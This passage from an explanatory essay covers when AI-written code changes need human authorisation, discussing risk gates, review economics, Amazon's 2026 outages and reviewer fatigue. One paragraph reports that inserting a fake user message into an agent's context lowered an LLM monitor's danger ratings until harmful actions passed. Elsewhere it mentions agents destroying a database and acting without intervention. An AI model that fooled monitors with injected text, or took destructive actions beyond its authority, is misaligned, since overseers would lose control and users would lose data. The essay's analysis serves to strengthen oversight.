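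Shared blind spots are a more serious concern than favouritism. If a writer and a reviewer learned from similar data, the reviewer may overlook a fault for the same reason the writer made it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes this in terms of miss rates. If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults, only 4% of faults will get past both when their mistakes are independent, but close to 20% will when they tend to miss the same ones. The argument is strongest when the reviewer sees only the code, with no description of what it should do.

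Experiments support a weaker version of this. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts that one model had written. Two reviews by that model in new conversations found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%, still missing more than 40%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so a more capable reviewer may account for much of the gain. Song also acknowledges that the records of the same-model reviews are incomplete.

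Using a different model for review can even make the results worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming-contest problems, then review and rewrite them without running the code.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
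| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

The percentages are the share of solutions that passed the tests. GPT-5.5 improved its own work considerably, so a model doesn't always repeat its mistakes. But it broke 13 of Claude's working solutions and fixed only three failing ones. In this experiment, the reviewer's ability mattered more than whether it was a different model. A reviewer that can only reject a diff, like RADAR's, cannot break working code in this way, but it can reject a sound diff, which takes up a person's time. Contest problems are also short and self-contained, so the results are weak evidence about side effects in a large system.

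A reviewer model reads text that the change's author controls, and some of it may be written to mislead the model. Zabolotnii describes a test of a monitor that paused an agent's action if a language model rated its danger at 3 out of 10 or higher. When the testers inserted a fake message from the user, the average rating of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and 12 of 30 runs were rated below 3. A comment in a diff claiming that the security team has approved the change might work the same way.

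A language model is therefore safest when it can send changes to a person but cannot override a failed gate. RADAR works this way at its default settings, because a model's high confidence cannot get approval for a diff that fails the risk score. This protects less than it appears to, since the risk score also comes from a language model and could miss the same faults. Adams and colleagues do not say which models write or review RACER's diffs, so readers cannot judge how much the models have in common.

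Some teams use a model's assessment only as advice. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes a Google team that attaches an AI-written summary to every pull request, listing what might break and how risky the change is, but leaves the decision to a person. Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* describes AI reviewers that approve some pull requests, with separate reviewers for infrastructure code and database migrations. They all start from the question, "If this is wrong in production, what user-facing behavior breaks?" This question is useful because it directs the model to the harm *H*, which an incident score largely leaves out. Rewind's account does not establish how accurate the answers are.

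### The four changes through RADAR's gates

RADAR's published rules settle only some of the four examples. The table assumes that a developer submits B, C and D under their own name, so the rules for human authors apply.

| Change | Likely outcome | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| A: rename | Lands without individual review, if engineers have approved the codemod | Whether one excluded file sends the whole rename to a person |
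| B: timeout | Probably goes to a person | Its risk score, and whether the model may approve a functional change |
| C: database | Unknown | Whether the blocked files include infrastructure code |
| D: rewrite | Goes to a person | Little, since a large rewrite is a sign of risk |

The rule for deterministic codemods helps with A, the 4,000-file rename, because it avoids the false alarms that size, reach and predicted risk would all raise. But a rename that large could easily touch some open-source code or financial systems, which the rule excludes. If Meta submits the rename in pieces, only the pieces containing excluded files need a reviewer.

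B would have to be among the safest 5% of diffs, and a new default timeout fits none of the safe categories. If the model can also approve functional changes, it might accept B as a simple edit to a number. None of the gates Adams and colleagues list counts how many services depend on the edited code.

C is the most worrying case. It edits about one line, its predicted risk could be very low, and the language model would receive the edit but not the Terraform plan. If the list of blocked files leaves out infrastructure code, C could pass every gate and delete the database. D would almost certainly get a human reviewer, although its expected harm is far smaller than C's. A team that copies RADAR should therefore add a gate that checks the infrastructure plan and another that limits reach.

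## Setting the threshold and deciding who must authorise

A percentile limit like RADAR's sets the share of changes that can merge without human review, but it does not show whether the reviews it requires are worthwhile. To find out, a team has to compare the effort a review takes with the loss it is likely to prevent.

### When a review pays for itself

Let *p* be the probability that a change causes an incident, *L* the loss if it does, and *e* the share of such faults that a reviewer would catch in time. A review then saves *e* × *p* × *L* on average. If it costs *c*, counting both the reviewer's time and the delay, the team should ask a person when

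*e* × *p* × *L* > *c*

which is the same as *p* > *c* ÷ (*e* × *L*).

Suppose a review costs $150, roughly an hour of an engineer's time, and catches half the faults. If an incident would cost $50,000, the threshold is 150 ÷ (0.5 × 50,000) = 0.6%. If it would cost $5 million, the threshold is 0.006%, or about one change in 17,000.

The first threshold is workable with a good risk model. When Meta tested iDiffLlama on diffs from 2023, the riskiest 5% caused an incident 0.9% of the time and the next 5% about 0.5%. At $50,000 per incident, reviewing the first group would save more than it costs, while reviewing the second would save slightly less than it costs. The cut-off should probably be a little lower, because people had usually reviewed those diffs already. If those reviews prevented half of the incidents, the rates without review would be twice as high, and reviewing the second group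 would also save more than it costs.

The second threshold, 0.006%, is too low to meet. Even among the half of Meta's diffs that iDiffLlama ranked safest, 0.04% caused incidents, more than six times the threshold. To be 95% confident that a class of changes stays below 0.006%, a company would need about 50,000 such changes in a row without an incident, and few companies will ever replace that many production databases.

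Severe classes of change need a hard rule, which costs little if the class is small. A team that reviews 20 database deletions a month at $150 each spends $36,000 a year, which is worthwhile if the reviews prevent one $5 million loss about every 140 years.

The table applies the formula to the four example changes, using the invented harm figures from the first section, a value of 50 cents per lost user-hour, and the assumption that every fault does its full harm. D takes longer to review because its 3,000 lines take six hours at 500 lines an hour.

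| Change | *L* | *p* | *e* | Cost of review | Average saving | Ask a person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rename | $50,000 | 0.1% | 50% | $150 | $25 | No |
| B: timeout | $200,000 | 5% | 20% | $150 | $2,000 | Yes |
| C: database | $12,000,000 | 5% | 90% | $150 | $540,000 | Yes |
| D: rewrite | $500 | 20% | 30% | $900 | $30 | No |

The values of *e* differ because some faults are much easier to see than others. The Terraform plan for C lists the database's deletion. B's single line doesn't show how hundreds of services will behave under load, so a load test might catch more than a reviewer would. D falls well short of the threshold for review, although a team may still want a person to read it so that someone understands the module.

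Most teams don't know their own *e*. They could measure it by planting known faults in a sample of changes, blocking those changes from merging, and counting how many of the faults reviewers find.

### When reviewers run out of time

The formula assumes that a team can always add review hours at the same hourly cost. In practice the hours are usually fixed, so the team ranks changes by the saving per hour of review and works down the list until the hours run out. The effective threshold is the saving per hour of the last change reviewed.

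This threshold depends on the workload. A team with 20 hours of review time a day can spend 15 minutes on each of 80 changes, which is 40% of the total if 200 arrive. If agents double the number of changes, the team can review only 20% of them, even though the changes are no safer than before.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, with the help of AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company came close to its target in the tenth month. By then it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

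The share of pull requests with a human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. If the starting figures all describe the same period, the number of pull requests with no human review rose about ninefold.

The remaining human reviews also included comments less often. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. A reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so these figures don't measure attention directly. But they do suggest that a company should not estimate its review capacity by counting approvals, because that count would make these reviewers look far more productive.

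He and colleagues recommend setting targets for review coverage and depth alongside output targets, and deciding in advance which pull requests can go without a human reviewer. Recording the largest expected loss among each week's unreviewed changes would also help. If that loss regularly exceeds *c* ÷ *e* ($300 in the example above), the company is losing more in incidents than it saves on reviewers. Changes that fall under a hard rule should stay out of the ranking and wait for a reviewer, however long the queue is.

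### Adding up small changes

Agents often deliver work as a stream of small changes, each of which may be too minor to justify a review. Suppose an agent submits 40 changes in a day, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a $50,000 incident, and a reviewer would catch half of the faults. Reviewing one change costs $150 and saves $25 on average, so a rule applied to each change separately would send none to a person. But the expected loss from all 40 is $2,000, and a reviewer would save $1,000 of that on average.

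The remedy is to keep a running total of *e* × *p* × *L* since the last human review and require another review when the total passes *c*. In this example, the seventh change would trigger a review of the whole group. A daily total would also fix Open Policy Agent's tutorial policy by stopping the second of two Terraform plans that each delete two servers.

The team has to choose what to add up:

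- Totals for each task catch an assignment that an agent has split into pieces.
- Totals for each agent catch one that has started to produce faulty work.
- Totals for each system catch several agents that are changing the same thing without knowing of each other.

A team can keep all three, since they take almost no compute. The reviewer should see the combined edits, not only the change that pushed the total over the threshold, because changes that are harmless separately can be disastrous together. For example, if one change turns off a database's backups and the next deletes the database, their order matters more than either score.

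Summing works badly for agents that repeat a routine job hundreds of times a day, because the total keeps reaching the limit and people start approving batches out of habit. For these agents, it is better to approve the instructions once and cap the number of changes per day, as Meta does with its runbooks.

### Rules based on paths, contracts or authorship

Few companies have the data to estimate *p* and *L* for every change, so most use a simpler trigger. The oldest is the location of the edited file. *A practical guide to risk-based code review* (Buenahora, 2026) describes a GitHub rule that lets a team require extra reviewers for chosen paths, such as the code that logs users in. Buenahora's employer, Cortex, sells tools for managing software teams. She also describes how the software company Tealium labels any pull request that exceeds 1,000 lines, touches a file without tests or alters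 a database's structure. The pull request's author can clear a label by splitting the change, adding tests or explaining the migration.

Rules based on file paths are easy to understand and hard to evade by accident. They are also crude, since a corrected comment in the login code needs the same approval as a new password check. Someone has to keep the list of paths up to date, and it can still miss many of the changes that cause incidents, as Meta found when its statistical model outperformed its experts' list of risky folders.

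The list can also vary with the task. In *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance*, Eun, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent a list that was drawn up before it started work. The list showed which files the agent could edit, which it could only read, which the task required and which were protected. They tried this on 40 maintenance tasks from one company and do not claim that it works in general. The protected category is the useful part for authorisation, because an attempt to edit a protected file is a clear reason to stop and ask.

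Grabowski (2026), in *The Spec Growth Engine*, bases authority on what a change alters and how easily the team can undo it. Each module has a contract, which states what it promises to the rest of the program, and a design, which covers its internals. Other modules may rely only on the contract. There are three levels of approval:

- HARD: a person must approve before the merge. This applies to breaking changes to a contract, new top-level boundaries, and rules that hold for the whole system.
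- SOFT: the agent can proceed, and a person reviews the change later. This applies to additions to a contract and to new components.
- AUTO: no person is involved. This applies to a module's internal design and to rewrites that leave its contract alone.

The agent does not choose the level. A program without a language model compares the written contracts with the actual imports and blocks any merge where one module uses another without declaring it. A later paper, *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026), describes a working version that classifies every change by what it can break. If a project delegates the approval of breaking changes to an agent, the HARD level no longer means that a person reviews the change before the merge.

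This scheme fits the expected-harm model better than a list of paths does, but it depends on how complete the contracts are. Change B alters a default that hundreds of services rely on. If the contract mentions that default, B is a breaking change and goes to a person, but if it lists only function names and the data they accept, B looks like an internal detail.

A third type of rule asks whether an AI system wrote the change. The table shows how each type would treat the four examples.

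| Rule based on | A: rename | B: timeout | C: database | D: rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths and owners | Person, if it touches a listed path | Person, if the library is listed | Person, if Terraform files are listed | No person |
| Contracts and reversibility | Person, if the function is public | Depends on the contract | Person, if the rules count lost data | No person |
| AI authorship | No person | Only if an AI wrote it | Only if an AI wrote it | Person |

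The authorship rule is certain to catch only D, whose expected loss is tiny. It also becomes less selective as AI use spreads. By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied were labelled as AI-authored, so the rule would have sent nearly all pull requests to a person.

The rule is also hard to enforce because it relies on developers to declare their use of AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers, and found traces of AI use in only 17% of pull requests by the end of the study period. The real share is probably much higher.

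### Amazon's outages in March 2026

Amazon's shopping site and app failed for nearly six hours in early March 2026, according to Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages*. The Financial Times then obtained an email from senior vice president Dave Treadwell and a briefing for a meeting about the site's recent problems. According to The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's report, *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, the briefing described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and linked them to AI-assisted changes. Junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change.

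Amazon disputed most of this. It denied having any such requirement (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*). In its published reply, Amazon stated that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and that the fault lay in systems that had let one team's mistake spread too far. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's explanation that an engineer had followed bad advice, which an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon added that none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

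Fortune reports that the Financial Times had seen two versions of the briefing, and that someone had removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. They may have been correcting an error or trying to avoid embarrassment. It is unclear from the published evidence whether the sign-off rule was ever in force.

Amazon's next steps are less disputed, though the details come second-hand. NDTV's *Amazon Announces 90-Day Code Safety Reset Amid AI-Related Outages. Know Details*, citing documents that Business Insider had seen, describes a 90-day programme covering about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers had to get each change reviewed by two people, record it in an approval tool, and pass automated checks based on the company's reliability rules. These requirements depended on which system the change affected, regardless of whether a person or an AI had written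 it.

The two main outages support that choice. On 2 March, checkout pages displayed wrong delivery times, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. Its AI assistant, Q, partly caused the outage. On 5 March, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders after someone deployed a change without going through the formal approval process. NDTV mentions no role for AI in the second outage. A rule for AI-assisted changes would have covered at most the smaller outage, and perhaps not even that one, since an engineer who has only read an agent's advice may not think of the change as AI-assisted. The number of reviewers made no difference to the larger outage, because the change never reached them. The deployment system should have blocked a change without an approval.

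A disruption at AWS in December 2025 had already caused a similar argument. An Amazon employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an agent resolve an issue "without intervention", The Stack reports. Amazon blamed a badly configured access role, which it said could have caused the same trouble with any tool, according to GeekWire. Both accounts can be true, since either narrower access for the agent or a required approval from a second person would probably have prevented the disruption.

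Requiring senior approval also takes up senior engineers' time, as the Financial Times' account illustrates. If one senior engineer supports four colleagues who each submit five AI-assisted changes a day, reviewing each change for 15 minutes takes five hours a day. Amazon's senior engineers probably had little time to spare, since the company had cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January. Techzine reports that several engineers blamed the cuts for an increase in urgent incidents, though Amazon denies that the cuts caused more disruptions.

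In October, Amazon announced a revised guideline for software engineers that puts more weight on outcomes and less on which tools they use (Terkowitz, 2026, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*). *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) also describes an emphasis on results for customers over the amount of AI use. The guideline covers what Amazon expects of engineers and does not set rules for approving changes.

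### How often people review agents' changes

Requiring human approval achieves little if people don't review the changes. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular GitHub repositories and found no recorded review for 61.4% of them. The table lists these figures separately from a fairer comparison, limited to repositories with pull requests from both agents and people.

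| | Agents, all repositories | Agents, shared repositories | People, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only AI reviewers | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| At least one human reviewer | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

Within the same repositories, people took part in reviews of agents' work about as often as in reviews of each other's. The 61.4% therefore reflects the projects where agents work more than how maintainers treat them. It also overstates neglect, because Duma and colleagues count an approval without comments as no review. But taking part does not always mean checking the code. About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI assistant, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on people's.

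Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the usual level for human work. However, for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent. The comparable figure for people's pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' work therefore gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

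For authorisation, the developer who instructs the agent should count as the author of the change. A developer who has misunderstood the task will give the agent the wrong instructions and then approve the result because of the same misunderstanding. Grigorev watched his agent the whole time and still let it destroy the DataTalks.Club database.

People who produce the most code may also get the least review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that a human other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI. The rate for AI pull requests was typically about eight points lower, but the gap disappeared in an analysis weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors account for it. For a group the paper calls fleet operators, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. In a fixed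 set of active repositories, it fell only to about 40%.

### Approval fatigue

Reviewers may also become less careful with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% from reviewers' earliest reviews to their latest. People who began approving more also tended to comment less.

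The agents may simply have improved, and Yu and colleagues can't rule this out because they didn't measure code quality. They did find that the pull requests had not become shorter and that each reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did. Over the same months, approval of human pull requests in those repositories fell. These findings don't distinguish fatigue from justified trust, since an experienced reviewer may have learned which faults a particular agent tends to make. Reviewers also took longer to respond (the median rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours), probably because their queues had grown.

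*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up, again found that approval rose for agents' pull requests but not for people's. It used data from the same collection, so it is not independent confirmation. Half the comments in its data were no more than 11 words long, too short for their wording to reveal much about how closely someone had read the code.

Even if fatigue explains the entire drop in comments, it raises the threshold only modestly. If *e* fell by 22%, from 0.5 to 0.39, the threshold for a $50,000 incident would rise from 0.6% to about 0.77%. *e* could plausibly fall much further when a system asks for approval dozens of times an hour, as a coding agent can when it requests permission for each command. The person approving the requests learns that nearly all of them are harmless, so a dangerous one that looks like the rest is easy to miss.

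Reviewers say they are more careful with AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matching questions about human and AI pull requests. About 61% said they require more evidence for AI pull requests. If some doubt remained, 43.9% would block an AI-authored change, compared with 19.4% for a human-authored one. For AI pull requests, 29.3% considered unclear ownership a prominent reason to pause a review, about twice the share for human work.

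These answers describe intentions, and they fit poorly with the rising approval rates Yu and colleagues observed. Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Singh and others told 385 developers that either a person or an AI had written a proposed edit. The label had no clear effect on which edits they accepted, but more complex code led them to accept more incorrect ones. Simplifying changes may therefore do more to keep reviewers alert than labelling them as AI-written.

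The companion paper *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes what persuades practitioners to spend time on an AI pull request. They wanted a limited scope, a reason grounded in the project, testing beyond the automatic checks, a contributor who answers questions, and someone to maintain the code after it merged. They did not consider AI authorship in itself a reason for rejection. Open-source projects seem to agree. The paper cites Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Of these 118, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement.

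### More gates or better-placed ones

People who want more human approval can argue that a $150 review is trivial beside a $12 million loss, and that the usual measures of quality could stay flat for years before a rare disaster. They can also point to accountability. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that approvals, code ownership and audits all assume an author who remains available to explain the change. An agent is no longer available once its session ends, so a person who approves its change takes on the role of explaining it, even if they find no faults.

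The argument for fewer gates is that each one takes reviewers' attention away from the others. Suppose a reviewer can read five changes a day carefully. Five changes carry an expected loss of $2,000 each, and another 45 carry $20 each. If only the five serious ones need approval and the reviewer catches half of the faults, the reviews save $5,000. If all 50 need approval and the reviewer spreads the same effort evenly, the share of faults caught, *e*, might fall to 0.1, and the reviews would save about $1,090, roughly a fifth as much.

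Data from the company that He and colleagues studied give this argument some support. Human review became much less common, yet the share of pull requests that were reverts did not rise, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-authored pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers acknowledge that these measures would miss a serious incident or a slow decline in code quality, so the results are reassuring mainly about ordinary faults.

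DORA, a long-running research programme on software delivery, surveyed companies about change approval well before coding agents existed. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) reports that approval by an outside body, such as a manager or a change advisory board, was associated with slower delivery and slower recovery, but not with fewer failed changes. These are correlations from surveys, and companies with fragile systems may be more likely to set up such boards. The finding also concerns approval by people far from the code, and the book favours review by colleagues on the same team.

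For most changes, the case for fewer gates is stronger, because the likely loss is small and reviewers have limited attention. The exceptions are changes that can destroy data, widen permissions or reach every user at once. These are rare enough for a person to examine each one properly, provided that person isn't also approving a steady stream of minor changes such as renames. No published trial has compared the number of incidents with fewer and more gates. A team can gather some evidence by sending a random 2% of its automatically approved changes to a reviewer and recording what the reviewer finds.

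### Tiers of authorisation

A practical scheme needs only a few levels.

| Tier | Typical changes | Who authorises | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Internal rewrites that pass their tests; output of an approved codemod | Nobody, apart from random audits | – |
| 1 | Reversible additions to a shared interface | An owner of the code | Within a day of merging |
| 2 | Changes where *e* × *p* × *L* exceeds *c*; shared defaults | An owner of an affected system | Before merging |
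| 3 | Deletion of stored data; wider permissions; global configuration | Two people, one responsible for what could be lost | Before the change takes effect |

A would fall in tier 0 once someone has approved the codemod, and so would D. B belongs in tier 2 and C in tier 3. Tier 1 suits only changes that the team can undo completely, because the review may come after users have the new version.

The second reviewer in tier 3 adds less than the first. If each independently catches half of the faults, the second adds only a quarter of the total, so the expected loss must be twice as high to justify the second reviewer's time. The second adds even less if each reviewer relies on the other to catch faults. Giving them different questions helps. For C, one person could check that the plan does what its author intended, and the other that a recent backup exists and that someone has successfully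 restored from it.

In tiers 2 and 3, the authoriser should be someone responsible for a system that the change could harm, and not the person who started the agent. The owner of the edited file is often the wrong choice. The library's maintainers own B's file, but the outage would occur in the services that use it. The authoriser also needs the raw evidence, such as the Terraform plan or the list of dependent services, because the agent's summary may contain the same mistake as the change.

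An approval should cover one exact version of the change and lapse if anyone edits the change. If no authoriser is available, a tier 3 change should wait. Emergencies need an exception because a strict gate could delay fixing an outage, but a named person should have to invoke it, and a review should follow the next day.
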